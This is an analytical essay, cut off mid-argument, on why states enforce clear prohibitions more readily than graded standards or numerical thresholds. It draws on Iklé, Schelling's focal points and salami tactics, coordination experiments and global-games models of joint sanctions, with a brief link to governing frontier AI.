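# Clear Prohibitions, Graded Standards and the Will to Enforce International Agreements

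## What has to happen after a violation is detected?

Governments have to enforce international agreements themselves, because no body above them has the power to punish violations. In *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, Dunworth (2019) describes what the parties to a treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons can do. They can consult the suspected state and send fact-finders. Under some treaties they can withdraw its privileges or impose sanctions, and they can take a serious case to the United Nations Security Council. General international law also allows a state to respond to another's breach with countermeasures. For example, when the United States thought that France had broken an air services agreement, it stopped French planes from landing, and a tribunal upheld its right to do so. The other parties may also suspend a treaty or leave it, though Dunworth doubts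 that governments will want to end a treaty that protects a common interest.

Courts add little to enforcement, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can refer a dispute to it only by mutual consent, and none has. When the Marshall Islands sued the nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith, only the United Kingdom had both joined the relevant treaty and accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court dismissed even that case, because it found that the two countries had no dispute it could judge.

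A detected breach therefore has consequences only if other parties choose to impose them, and most serious penalties require several states to act together. This takes political will, meaning that governments are ready to accept the drawbacks of acting once they know of a breach. States might act together more often against a breach of a flat ban ("no gas") than against one that is a matter of degree. If so, the people who draft agreements have some influence over enforcement through the wording of a rule, even though they cannot choose who will break it. Whether flat bans are enforced more often also matters for proposals to give a jointly run body a monopoly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because any national project would then be a breach.

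### Iklé's argument

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote the classic statement of this problem while governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Much of the debate was about whether anyone could detect a secret test. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection alone would not deter a government, which must also fear that the consequences will outweigh its gains from cheating.

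He developed the point in a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961, "After Detection—What?". He wrote that a government will cheat even under excellent inspection if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. It might discourage a response by threatening the other parties or dividing them. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts how Weimar Germany divided Britain and France by playing on their differences over the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty. A violator can circumvent an embargo by finding other suppliers, or absorb the penalty if what it has gained is worth more.

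In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) highlights Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. For example, if one side tests in secret, the other resumes testing. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

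Some simplified algebra, which is not Iklé's own, shows why the difference matters. Let *G* be the violator's gain, *d* the chance of detection and *r* the chance that the others respond once they have detected the breach. The probability of a response is then *dr*. If the response is merely restorative, the violator loses only its gain, so cheating brings it (1 − *dr*)*G* on average, which is positive unless a response is certain. Iklé described the violator's view of this bargain as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the response also inflicts a loss *P*, the average return falls to (1 − *dr*)*G* − *drP*, which is negative once *P* exceeds *G*(1 − *dr*)/*dr*.

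If detection is 90% likely but a response to a detected breach is only 10% likely, the extra loss needed to deter a violation is about ten times the gain. Perfect detection would lower that figure only to nine times, whereas raising the chance of response to 20% would lower it to about four and a half. Analysts of inspection have since built fuller models on similar lines. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), for example, combines the probability of detection with the value the evader places on evasion.

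Punishing a violator also hurts the punishers. Iklé thought that a violation should remove the injured parties' doubts about the violator's intentions, and that they should then give up negotiated restraint and rearm. To deter a breach, they would have to show in advance that they were ready for a "double sacrifice" of a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race. He was not confident that they would be, because an injured government might not want to risk its other long-term policies over an evasion that had already succeeded.

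He also thought world opinion was impotent, partly because "memory is so short". Political and economic sanctions might impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and he doubted they would work without military measures to back them. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

Later cases mostly support his pessimism. In 2001, Roberts found few cases in which other states had restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating country. Koch and colleagues examined four long-running violations and found that only one ended peacefully in compliance. They concede that their sample is skewed because every case in it began with a breach, which excludes states that complied because they feared a response.

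### From evidence to response

Several steps must succeed before a violation is punished. Someone must detect the act and establish who did it. The other parties must then agree that it is a breach, settle on a penalty, and bear the burden of imposing it. Clearer rules could help with some of these steps but not others.

The wording of a rule makes some difference to detection because it determines what inspectors have to look for. Roberts contrasts the fairly sharp line between testing and not testing a nuclear device with the unclear line in biology, where states may do defensive research but not offensive research. Someone monitoring the Soviet Union in 1961 could keep a few advanced instruments pointed at its test sites, while someone monitoring biological work has to judge the purpose of a laboratory. However, weapons in a sealed warehouse are as hard to find under a flat ban as under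 a more complicated rule.

Attribution depends even less on the rule. Everyone may know that an attack took place and was illegal without knowing who was behind it. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, rivals of the West rely on this, using cyberattacks and soldiers without insignia to create enough uncertainty to delay an accusation. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, argues that better detection may even make matters worse if it reveals attacks that the victim cannot attribute to anyone, and that new technology strengthens deterrence only if it makes the victim more ready to retaliate.

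A clear rule helps most when the parties have to agree that an act is a breach. It settles whether such an act is prohibited, but governments can still disagree about what happened. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The dispute was over the evidence, so redrafting the ban would not have helped. Roberts reports that many allies came away thinking they could not trust Washington to get its facts straight.

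The Krasnoyarsk radar is a better case for clear drafting. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In 1983 the Americans discovered a large radar under construction in Siberia, 700 km from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. For years Moscow offered explanations and compromises, but Washington insisted that the radar be dismantled. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to destroy it, and its foreign minister admitted that it had been a clear violation. Koch and colleagues attribute this outcome to American persistence and the change of government under Gorbachev, rather than to the treaty's wording. They also note that America's allies, who were not parties to the treaty, doubted that the breach was serious. Governments can therefore recognize a violation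 without being much concerned about it.

Parties that agree a breach has occurred can still disagree about the penalty. In *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, Dorn and Scott (2000) survey many incentives and disincentives, and having so many options gives reluctant governments plenty to argue about. A clear prohibition could help a little, because if any instance of the act is a breach, the parties can set the penalty in advance. If the breach is a matter of degree, they may also argue about what penalty is proportionate. Koch and colleagues recommend agreeing on responses in advance, but they expect this to be especially difficult when many states are involved. Parties may also fail to foresee a violation. When the two sides signed the 1972 treaty, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it.

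The wording of an agreement cannot reduce the burden of enforcing it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's, because the cheating did not put them at risk. Koch and colleagues suggest that unequal stakes may matter most. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared far more about the forbidden activity than the enforcers cared about stopping it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has described a wide gap between the technical means of verification and political will. Unlike technical solutions, political progress can be reversed almost overnight.

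### Free riding and coordination

States may agree that a breach occurred and all want it punished, but still do nothing. This can happen for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

One is free riding. Suppose a violator has two neighbours, and each can impose an embargo. An embargo costs the state that imposes it 3 units of lost trade and gives each neighbour 2 units of security. If both impose one, each gains 4 and loses 3, ending up 1 ahead. If only one does, it ends up 1 behind, while the other gains 2 and loses nothing. Each does better by staying out, whatever it expects the other to do. So neither acts, although both would have preferred the joint embargo.

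Enforcement in this example is what economists call a public good, because it benefits those who did not contribute to it as well as those who did. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* analyses environmental treaties in those terms, and Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, refers to a "sanctioners' dilemma". The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes a general hope among governments and experts that, if an agreement runs into trouble, "someone else will take care of it".

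The other obstacle is coordination. If the violator in the example could replace one lost supplier but not two, a neighbour that imposed an embargo alone would lose 3 and achieve nothing. If both took part, the violator would give way and each neighbour would end up 2 ahead. A neighbour could no longer benefit without taking part, because the embargo would fail without both. Each would therefore want to join if the other did, but not otherwise. Joint action and inaction are both stable outcomes, and which one the neighbours reach depends on what each expects of the other. Britain and France were in something like this position in the 1920s. According to Koch and colleagues, Germany complied more when the two acted together.

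The clarity of a violation mainly affects coordination among the states that might punish it. A free rider may be certain that a breach has occurred, and that everyone else knows it, and still prefer to leave the punishment to others. But a state that is willing to act with others needs some assurance that they have seen the same thing and judged it the same way. An unambiguous violation, meaning one that all the other parties recognise as a breach, each knowing that the others do, can supply part of that assurance. The formal model of joint punishment addresses how much confidence a state needs before it will join.

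The two obstacles are not perfectly separate. Both can be present in a large coalition, where a state may hope that enough others will join without it. Vague rules also give free riders a respectable excuse. Roberts remarks that some governments must find it more convenient to argue with the United States about evidence than to sign up for punitive measures, and arguing about the meaning of "adequate" would be just as convenient. A clear rule removes that excuse, but these governments would still save money by staying out.

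### Three kinds of rule

A *clear prohibition* bans a kind of act outright, such as using chemical weapons, so any instance is a breach. A *numerical threshold* sets a precise cutoff on a continuous quantity. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of 150 km or more. A *graded standard* is a rule whose breach is a matter of degree or judgment, such as a duty to maintain "adequate safeguards" or to negotiate in good faith.

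A single treaty can contain both clear prohibitions and graded standards, and its title doesn't reliably show which. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear prohibition for a government that sprays anthrax on an enemy. But when a government grows anthrax to test a vaccine, the ban works more like a graded standard, because other states have to decide whether the quantities and the secrecy fit the stated purpose.

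A precise numerical limit leaves little room for interpretation, but it may not be a *salient threshold*, a limit that stands out to everyone as different in kind from the points on either side of it. A missile that flies 155 km threatens nearly the same towns as one that flies 145 km, and negotiators who set the limit at 150 km could have picked 140 or 160 without changing the purpose of the rule. Anyone with good measurements can tell that the longer-range missile is illegal, but it is much less certain that other governments will think the violation demands a response, and expect one another to think so. The step from no missiles to one missile is easier to notice, and a government would find it harder to dismiss as trivial.

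## Why did Schelling think some limits hold better than others?

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, thought that a limit could be precise and still be a poor place to stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked how people act together when they cannot talk to each other, and used the answer to explain why enemies sometimes keep a war limited.

### Focal points

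Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. Each must guess where the other will go, which depends on what the other expects in turn, so knowing where the other would like to go is not enough. They need a place that each is sure the other will also find obvious. Schelling used the term *focal point* for an outcome that people who cannot confer choose because each expects the others to notice it too.

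Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When he offered people a prize for naming the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. In another puzzle, they had to meet someone in New York City without being told where or when. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also gave people a map and asked where two parachutists who had landed separately should look for each other. In one version, seven out of eight chose the bridge on the map.

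A good focal point is usually conspicuous, but it also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Precedent or accident can also single out an option. In a game where two players had to write down the same letter, one player proposed R just before the organiser banned further communication, and most people on both sides then wrote R. For the same reason, a treaty rule already on paper has an advantage over rules that nobody has proposed.

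Extra detail can obscure a focal point. Schelling asked pairs of people, one with an income of $100 and the other $150, to split a $25 tax bill without conferring, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead. He remarked that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome can exploit this by finding several definitions for every term. A government accused of breaking a treaty can likewise find several definitions for the treaty's terms.

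### "No gas" and "no nuclears"

Two countries at war may both want to keep the fighting from spreading but have little chance to negotiate. Schelling concluded that any tacit agreement between them needs terms that differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

His main example was poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have tried other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer to the losing side. But "some gas" raises questions that "no gas" avoids about how much, where and in what circumstances, and each side could only have guessed at the other's answers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling didn't think it explained the restraint.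 He thought the protocol gave governments an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the threat that the other side would use gas too enforced it.

*Arms and Influence* (1966) extends the argument to nuclear weapons. "No nuclears" is simple compared with a rule that permits some use. If ten weapons are acceptable, why not eleven, or a hundred? If commanders may use them only on troops in the field, how near can the troops be to a village? Even a single exception for a uniquely important bridge would make it easier to find a second target almost as important.

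Critics of this distinction said that a small nuclear weapon was just another kind of artillery. In an appendix to the earlier book, Schelling largely accepted their point about the physics. By 1960 engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ordinary battlefield use, so their effects no longer gave much reason to treat them as a separate class. But he thought a limit holds because each side expects the other to observe it. The new range of sizes made "none" a more attractive limit, because it left no natural gap between small weapons and large ones.

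Schelling suggested a test in which several people each write down a limit on nuclear weapons, as simple or elaborate as they like, and win a prize only if their answers match. He predicted that people who chose simple all-or-none limits would find partners and that the rest would find few or none. He didn't report running this test, and he said it would not prove which limits would last in a war.

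Schelling said he was concerned with more than making violations easy to recognise. Crossing a stable limit also had to be "an overt and dramatic act", one that left both sides unsure whether they would find another limit in time. A limit on the size of each bomb might be quite easy to verify and still do badly on this test. The fear of not finding another limit keeps both sides from crossing. It also gives the injured side a reason to respond, because if it lets a dramatic breach pass, the enemy may conclude that it has accepted the new situation.

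This does not rule out numerical limits altogether. The 38th parallel, which divided North and South Korea before the war, is only a number, but as Schelling put it, such lines are "on everybody's map". He also noticed that negotiators tend towards round figures and equal shares. A treaty could therefore make a number conspicuous through repetition and publicity. Even so, other round numbers would be close by, as they were with Iraq's 150 km missile limit.

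### Korea

Korea was Schelling's fullest example of limited war. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu, the river that marks most of the border with China. The other side did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb the vital area around the southern port of Pusan, and it attacked American ships at sea only with shore guns. Schelling observed that the fighting within those limits was about as intense as in the world wars.

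These limits had little to do with military effects. Schelling pointed out that the land just north of the Yalu resembles the land just south of it, and that Chinese soldiers differ no more from North Korean soldiers than nuclear weapons do from conventional ones. Yet governments treat the arrival of another country's troops as a change in the war itself. He saw the same thing in Indochina, where the United States gave the French equipment but no combat troops. If it had sent some, it would have struggled to convince anyone that it would not send more.

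The Korean War does not fit this account neatly. The 38th parallel was the most conspicuous line on the peninsula, yet both armies crossed it in 1950. China then tried to warn that it would fight rather than let the Americans occupy all of the North. Schelling thought Washington had misread the warnings, and Chinese troops entered in force in November. He attributed their entry mainly to the military need to stop an American conquest, not to anger that the Americans had broken an understood rule.

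So conspicuous lines did not restrain either side while it thought it could win. But Schelling claimed only to give a better idea of where warring states might stop, not how likely they were to stop. He also named three possible stopping places in Korea (the parallel, the Yalu and the peninsula's narrow "waist"), and whichever one the armies had settled on would have looked like a focal point in hindsight. The theory does rule out most other lines across Korea, but the case supports it less strongly than the war's end near the parallel might suggest.

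### Salami tactics

If a limit has no natural stopping place, an opponent can pass it in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling says that a child must have invented these "salami tactics". A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, with no more of him in the water than before. He starts to wade, at first no deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

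States do much the same. They stop a convoy or fly over a border, and if anyone objects, they say it was an accident or nobody had authorised it. If nobody objects, they carry on, and they now have a precedent. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the method as a series of limited faits accomplis, small gains that a state takes before its opponent can react, and treats it as a way to expand without a major war.

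A made-up example shows why a continuous scale encourages this. Suppose a defender holds territory worth 100, an attacker takes it in slices worth 1 each, and the defender loses 10 by resisting. No single slice is worth a fight, although the whole territory is. A defender who could foresee the entire sequence would want to stop it early. But the case for resisting at the fourth slice is almost the same as at the fifth, and the defender loses only 1 more by waiting. The attacker therefore has no particular reason to expect resistance at the next slice.

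If there is a river after the fifth slice and the defender gives it up, both sides will doubt that the defender will make a stand anywhere else. The sixth slice is still worth only 1 in itself, but surrendering it may mean losing the remaining 95, so it is well worth fighting for even at a loss of 10. Schelling described a bargainer in a similar position. Someone who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, but if he goes to 49%, his opponent will assume that he will keep conceding.

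A graded standard is especially easy to erode in this way. A government that has promised "adequate safeguards" can delay one report, then reduce the staff who write the next. But even a flat ban like "don't go in the water" can be eroded, as the child does by arguing about what counts as "in". Schelling said that most commitments are ambiguous in detail, and he thought that communist governments had sent "volunteers" to foreign conflicts to get around a commitment without quite breaking it. A clear prohibition protects against salami tactics only if the act it bans is fairly well defined.

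According to Schelling, West Berlin did have clear boundaries. It was so small that the Western troops there could not overlook even minor encroachments, and the Soviets had not dared to cross into it. He thought a state that cannot draw such a clear line might benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not. He believed the Soviets had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. A coalition would probably find it hard to acquire a reputation for overreacting, since several governments would have to agree to do so.

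Schelling faced the problem of stopping places himself. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recounts a memo Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them selectively, to show resolve and raise the shared risk rather than to destroy military targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later said the problem was that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and eventually someone would decide it was better to strike first with everything. Gavin assumes that Schelling meant the plan only for a war the West was already losing. Even so, Nitze's objection is close to what Schelling himself had written about "some nuclears".

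### Testing focal points in the laboratory

Economists have since tested Schelling's puzzles much more carefully. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule write that it is well established that people can coordinate on focal points, but that nobody has firmly established how. The main doubt is about what happens when people disagree over which outcome is best.

Schelling had also tested a game with unequal prizes. Both players won something if they matched, but player A got $3 and player B $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's. He took this as a success. By his figures, however, a randomly chosen pair would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with about 76% in the version with equal prizes and 50% for two people tossing coins. The samples were small and informal, but they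 hint that people coordinate less well when they prefer different outcomes, a weakness he did not dwell on.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich examined that weakness in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one task, they asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing a Chicago skyscraper to go to. When the two players' payoffs were equal, most people coordinated on the building with the salient name. But when each player did better at a different building, even by a minute amount, the names had much less effect and players often failed to coordinate.

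Once the players' preferences differ, each has to wonder whether the other will insist or give way, even though both still lose by failing to meet. They miss each other if both insist or if both give way. The researchers suspected that people reason only a step or two ahead of a partner they imagine to be naive, instead of settling directly on what everyone would expect.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people choose the salient option more reliably when their payoffs were equal, but didn't change how often they matched when their payoffs were unequal. With unequal payoffs, they matched about as often as predicted by a standard model in which each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the options. In Schelling's heads-or-tails game, that model predicts that players will match 48% of the time, slightly less often than if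 they tossed coins.

Other evidence does support Schelling's claim that focal points matter even when people can talk and their interests conflict. The American Economic Association describes an experiment by Isoni and colleagues (2014) in which two players, who could communicate through a computer, bargained over disks on a board. A disk's position did not affect its value or who could claim it, but the layout still seemed to influence the result, apparently because it suggested that each player should take the disks on their own side.

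States that might punish a violator almost never have equal stakes. One may depend on the violator's oil while another holds its bank deposits, so each would like the sanctions to fall on the other's business. This resembles the unequal games, in which both players want to act together but disagree about how. A clear breach might convince all the states that they should respond, yet leave them unable to agree on a response. If Parravano and Poulsen's result carries over, agreeing could be just as hard after a grave breach as after a minor one. A conspicuous penalty, agreed in advance, might therefore help as much as a conspicuous rule.

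I would not push the comparison too far.

The people in these experiments usually played once and could not talk, whereas governments can confer for weeks, compensate each other and expect to meet again. The results show that small conflicts of interest can stop people from coordinating on a focal point, but not how often real coalitions fail for this reason.

### Two adversaries and everyone else

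In her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, Anne-Marie Slaughter writes that Schelling's players "start apart", usually as adversaries, and find some connection by bargaining. His theory of limits is mostly about two such players who can hurt each other. A country whose enemy uses gas has an obvious reason to respond and may be able to use gas itself.

Two enemies keep to a limit because each fears what the other will do once the limit is gone, but a third country may have no such fear. Nobody has attacked it, and it has the usual free rider's reasons to stay out.

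Some of Schelling's remarks do bear on outsiders. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he suggested that gangsters obey an old gang leader because each expects the others to help punish disobedience. He also thought that people who want to revolt need an unmistakable signal, so that each can count on safety in numbers. But both examples are about coordination, and neither explains why a free rider would join in.

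Schelling also explained why a single great power might step in. If the United States defended India against China, he argued, it would do so less for India's sake than to preserve its reputation for resisting aggression elsewhere. He compared the United States to a disciplinarian who punishes an assault to maintain discipline, whatever the victim wants. But most governments have no such worldwide reputation to protect. Even American action was hard to predict. Schelling wrote that nobody in May 1950 could confidently have guessed what the United States would do about an attack on South Korea, although the 38th parallel was about as conspicuous as a border can be.

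His theory therefore gives good reasons to expect that two adversaries will find "no gas" easier to keep than "some gas". But the claim that other states will punish whoever uses gas first needs a separate argument. It would have to explain why outsiders would accept the burden of punishing, and why a clear breach would make each of them more confident that the rest will join in.

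## Why might states punish a clear breach together but not a graded one?

Outside states may not punish a breach unless each is fairly confident that the others will join in. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) modelled that confidence in *Why norms are categorical* to explain why so many norms depend on the kind of act rather than on how much harm it does. For example, governments sanction a ruler for using chemical weapons but have no comparable rule against killing more than a certain number of civilians, although the deaths are presumably what they care about.

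One explanation is that states can coordinate punishment around a category, but usually not around a continuous quantity that each measures with some error. The argument adapts the theory of global games, which economists have used to explain bank runs and currency attacks. There too, each player's best choice depends on what the others do, and small errors of perception can change the outcome completely.

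### The two witnesses

Two states witness a transgression. Each has its own imperfect evidence and decides, without consulting the other, whether to impose sanctions. Its payoff depends on what both of them do:

| | The other state sanctions | The other state abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **This state sanctions** | *a* | *b* |
| **This state abstains** | *c* | *d* |

The model assumes that *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, so each state wants to do whatever the other does. If a state thinks the other will sanction with probability *x*, it can expect *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* from sanctioning and *xc* + (1 − *x*)*d* from abstaining. Sanctioning is the better choice when *x* is greater than

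*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

This is the *punishment cutoff*. A state prefers to punish only if it thinks the probability that the other state will punish is above this cutoff. The term *d* − *b* is what a state loses by acting alone, and *a* − *c* is what it loses by staying out of a joint response. A state with a lot to lose by acting alone has a cutoff close to 1.

In the earlier example of an embargo that works only if both neighbours take part (each gains 2 if they do, and loses 3 if it acts alone), the cutoff is 3/5, so each will join if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to. In the free-riding version, a neighbour would not join even if it were certain the other would. The model excludes free-riding by setting *a* greater than *c*. The justification is that other states may penalise a government that fails to sanction when they expect it to. This assumption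 is standard in theories of norms but doubtful for many treaties.

Hoffman and colleagues use the values *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 4, which give a cutoff of 0.67. With these values, two states do no better by sanctioning together than by both abstaining. Enforcers of a treaty would probably prefer a joint response to joint abstention. If *a*, the value of a joint response, were 5, the cutoff would fall to 0.57, still above one half.

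### Why a numerical threshold unravels

Suppose the rule is to sanction any government that kills more than 10,000 civilians. Each state makes its own estimate, which may be wrong by up to 1,000 in either direction. A state whose estimate is exactly 10,000 knows that the other state's estimate is as likely to be below the threshold as above it, so it puts the chance that the other will sanction at 50%. With the payoffs above, it can expect 2 from sanctioning and 3 from abstaining, so it abstains.

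An estimate slightly above the threshold of 10,000 is not enough to change a state's decision. In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues calculate how a state's confidence rises as its estimate moves away from the threshold. By their formula, the chance that the other state's estimate is also above 10,000 reaches two thirds only when a state's own estimate is about 10,367. Each state will therefore ignore estimates between 10,000 and 10,367.

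But each state can work out that the other is doing this. The threshold is now 10,367, and a state with exactly that estimate again sees a 50% chance that the other will sanction. It will wait for an estimate of about 10,734, and so on. After 28 steps the threshold has passed 20,000, and nothing in the model stops it from rising further. If the cutoff is below one half, the threshold falls instead, because each state would rather sanction too early than be left out. The threshold stays in place only if the cutoff is exactly one half.

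The states also cannot solve the problem by agreeing to treat every estimate above 10,000 as a breach. A state with an estimate of 10,050 still knows that its estimate is close to the threshold and that the other state's may well be below it.

Governments probably do not reason through 28 steps, but norms unravelled in computer simulations whose players did not reason at all. Yoeli and colleagues started all players at one threshold, let more successful strategies spread, and had about 5% of players switch strategies at random each round. Hoffman and colleagues report that the average threshold drifted until everybody either always sanctioned or never did. A rule could decay similarly as governments learn from going unpunished in marginal cases.

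More accurate measurement would slow this down. If other states could measure a missile's range to within 1 km, then by the same arithmetic each step would raise the working limit on Iraq's missiles, which starts at 150 km, by only 0.37 km. A missile that flew 155 km would go unpunished only after 14 steps. In the model, precise measurement cannot make a numerical threshold permanently safe, but a threshold might still last a long time.

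### Why a flat ban can hold

Now suppose the rule bans chemical weapons outright, and each state tests for residue after a suspected attack. Before testing, both think there is a 20% chance that someone used the weapons. Each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the other.

Of 10,000 suspected attacks, 2,000 are real. The first state gets a positive result in 1,900 of these, and the other state also gets one in 1,805 of those cases. In the 8,000 false alarms, the first state gets 400 positive results, and the other shares only 20. The first state has 2,300 positive results in total, and the other shares 1,825 of them, or 79%. This is above the cutoff of 67%, so the first state imposes sanctions after a positive result if it expects the other to follow the rule. After a negative result, the chance that the other state has a positive one is only 6%, so the first state abstains.

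The crucial difference is the jump from 6% to 79%. No test result leaves a state close to 50%, and the rule can work for any cutoff between the two figures. But the states could also settle on ignoring the ban, because if each expects the other to do nothing about a positive result, neither has a reason to act. In this model, a clear prohibition makes joint punishment possible but not certain.

Poor evidence can undo the advantage of a clear prohibition. If each test is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, a state with a positive result is only 65% confident that the other state also has one, which is just below the cutoff. If the tests are wrong 5% of the time but only 5% of suspected attacks are real, that confidence is 50%, the same as at a numerical threshold. This may be part of what went wrong in the Yellow Rain affair.

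A larger coalition also needs better evidence. If five states must all act for the sanctions to work, a state with a positive test thinks it 67% likely that the other four have one too, which is barely enough to act. With eleven states the figure is 49%, which is too low. These figures assume the states make their mistakes independently. Allies who share intelligence will more often get the same result, which makes it easier for them to act jointly, even when that result is wrong.

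The cutoffs may also differ between states. A state that depends heavily on the violator's oil might need to be 85% sure that others will join the sanctions, but after a positive test it can be only 79% sure. If the sanctions can't work without that state, the others will see no point in starting them.

Hoffman and colleagues treat the transgression as random, but real violators choose what to do. Under a numerical limit, a violator can go slightly over and leave the other states unsure how the rest will respond. It can also remove the jump in confidence under a flat ban by choosing an act near the edge of the definition, like Schelling's child, who puts only his feet in the water.

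### When states can enforce a graded rule

The result depends on noise in how states measure harm. Two states that could both measure it perfectly could enforce any threshold. A coarse scale can also make a threshold enforceable, despite some error. If harm comes in ten levels and estimates may be off by one level, a threshold can hold for cutoffs between 0.33 and 0.67. With twenty levels and errors of up to two levels, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. A scale with a few widely spaced grades therefore works somewhat like a category.

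States may also care directly about the amount of harm. So far the payoffs have not depended on the number of deaths, which is the least realistic part of the model. Suppose instead that sanctioning brings each state an extra benefit, whether or not the other joins in, and that this benefit grows by 1 for every 50,000 deaths. A state that sees a 50% chance that the other will sanction is then indifferent between sanctioning and not sanctioning when the extra benefit is 1, so the two could sustain a threshold at 50,000 deaths. They still could not sustain one at 10,000, even if the treaty named that figure. Hoffman and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that the states' own payoffs determine any threshold they can enforce, so negotiators cannot set it wherever it would do the most good.

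This makes the theory more believable, because governments do sometimes act against mass killing. It suggests that they will eventually respond to a graded breach, but perhaps long after the violator has passed the written limit.

States could also commit in advance to respond once a breach reaches a given level, so that none would have to guess whether the others will act. A single authority doesn't have to guess either. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company for exceeding a pollution limit without wondering whether a second agency will sue too. Domestic law has many numerical thresholds for this reason, and their success there is weak evidence that they would work between states.

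States can also pool their information. In the model they decide without talking, but France and the United States could enforce a threshold on civilian deaths if they could commit to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations. Hoffman and colleagues compare this to a rule that Harvard students may wear flip-flops only when the large thermometer overlooking Harvard Square, which everyone can see, shows 95 degrees or more. But a reluctant government may shade its estimate or withhold some of its evidence, so the model matters most when governments do not trust one another's reports.

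A simpler explanation is that people may favor flat bans because categories are easier to notice, remember and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays a part but doubt that it fully explains flat bans, which also survive when the stakes are high and officials have time to deliberate. One of their examples is the American decision not to use gas at Iwo Jima, although Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more humane. In that case, however, a government was restraining itself, so the example is weak evidence about whether several governments would punish someone else. A better test would be whether, as they predict, people rely more on categories when punishment takes several people than when one person can act alone.

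### One public ruling

If a graded standard is hard to enforce because each state must guess how the others will judge a breach, a ruling they all accept might solve the problem. Weingast studied a similar problem between citizens and their rulers in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens, and argues that democracy lasts only if officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their power. He returned to the problem in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), which begins with the simplest case, a sovereign and two citizens.

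A made-up example shows why the two citizens may fail to act together. Suppose the ruler can survive the opposition of one citizen but not of both, and each citizen loses 1 by resisting. The ruler seizes land worth 3 from Anna and offers Ben 1 to keep quiet. If Ben helps Anna, he loses 1 and gives up the bribe. His main reason to help is that Anna may do the same for him when the ruler tries to seize his land. But he can count on that only if they agree on which acts to resist together, and they may have different ideas about their rights. Weingast thought citizens would struggle to resolve such asymmetries on their own. A constitution can help by stating in advance what they will resist together, and a ruler who expects them to unite has a reason to obey it.

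The two witnesses in the earlier model are interchangeable, so the model leaves out the possibility that a violator could divide them. A state that breaks a treaty may offer one neighbour cheap gas while threatening another. Under a clear rule, the favoured neighbour knows that a breach has occurred, but it will refuse the gas only if it cares enough about future breaches.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) ask what kind of ruling could get punishers to act together. They describe a seller and two buyers who trade repeatedly. The seller can gain by doing things that a buyer considers a breach of contract, but each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period, and the seller is deterred only if both buyers do so. The buyers see everything the seller does, so their only difficulty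 is how to classify it.

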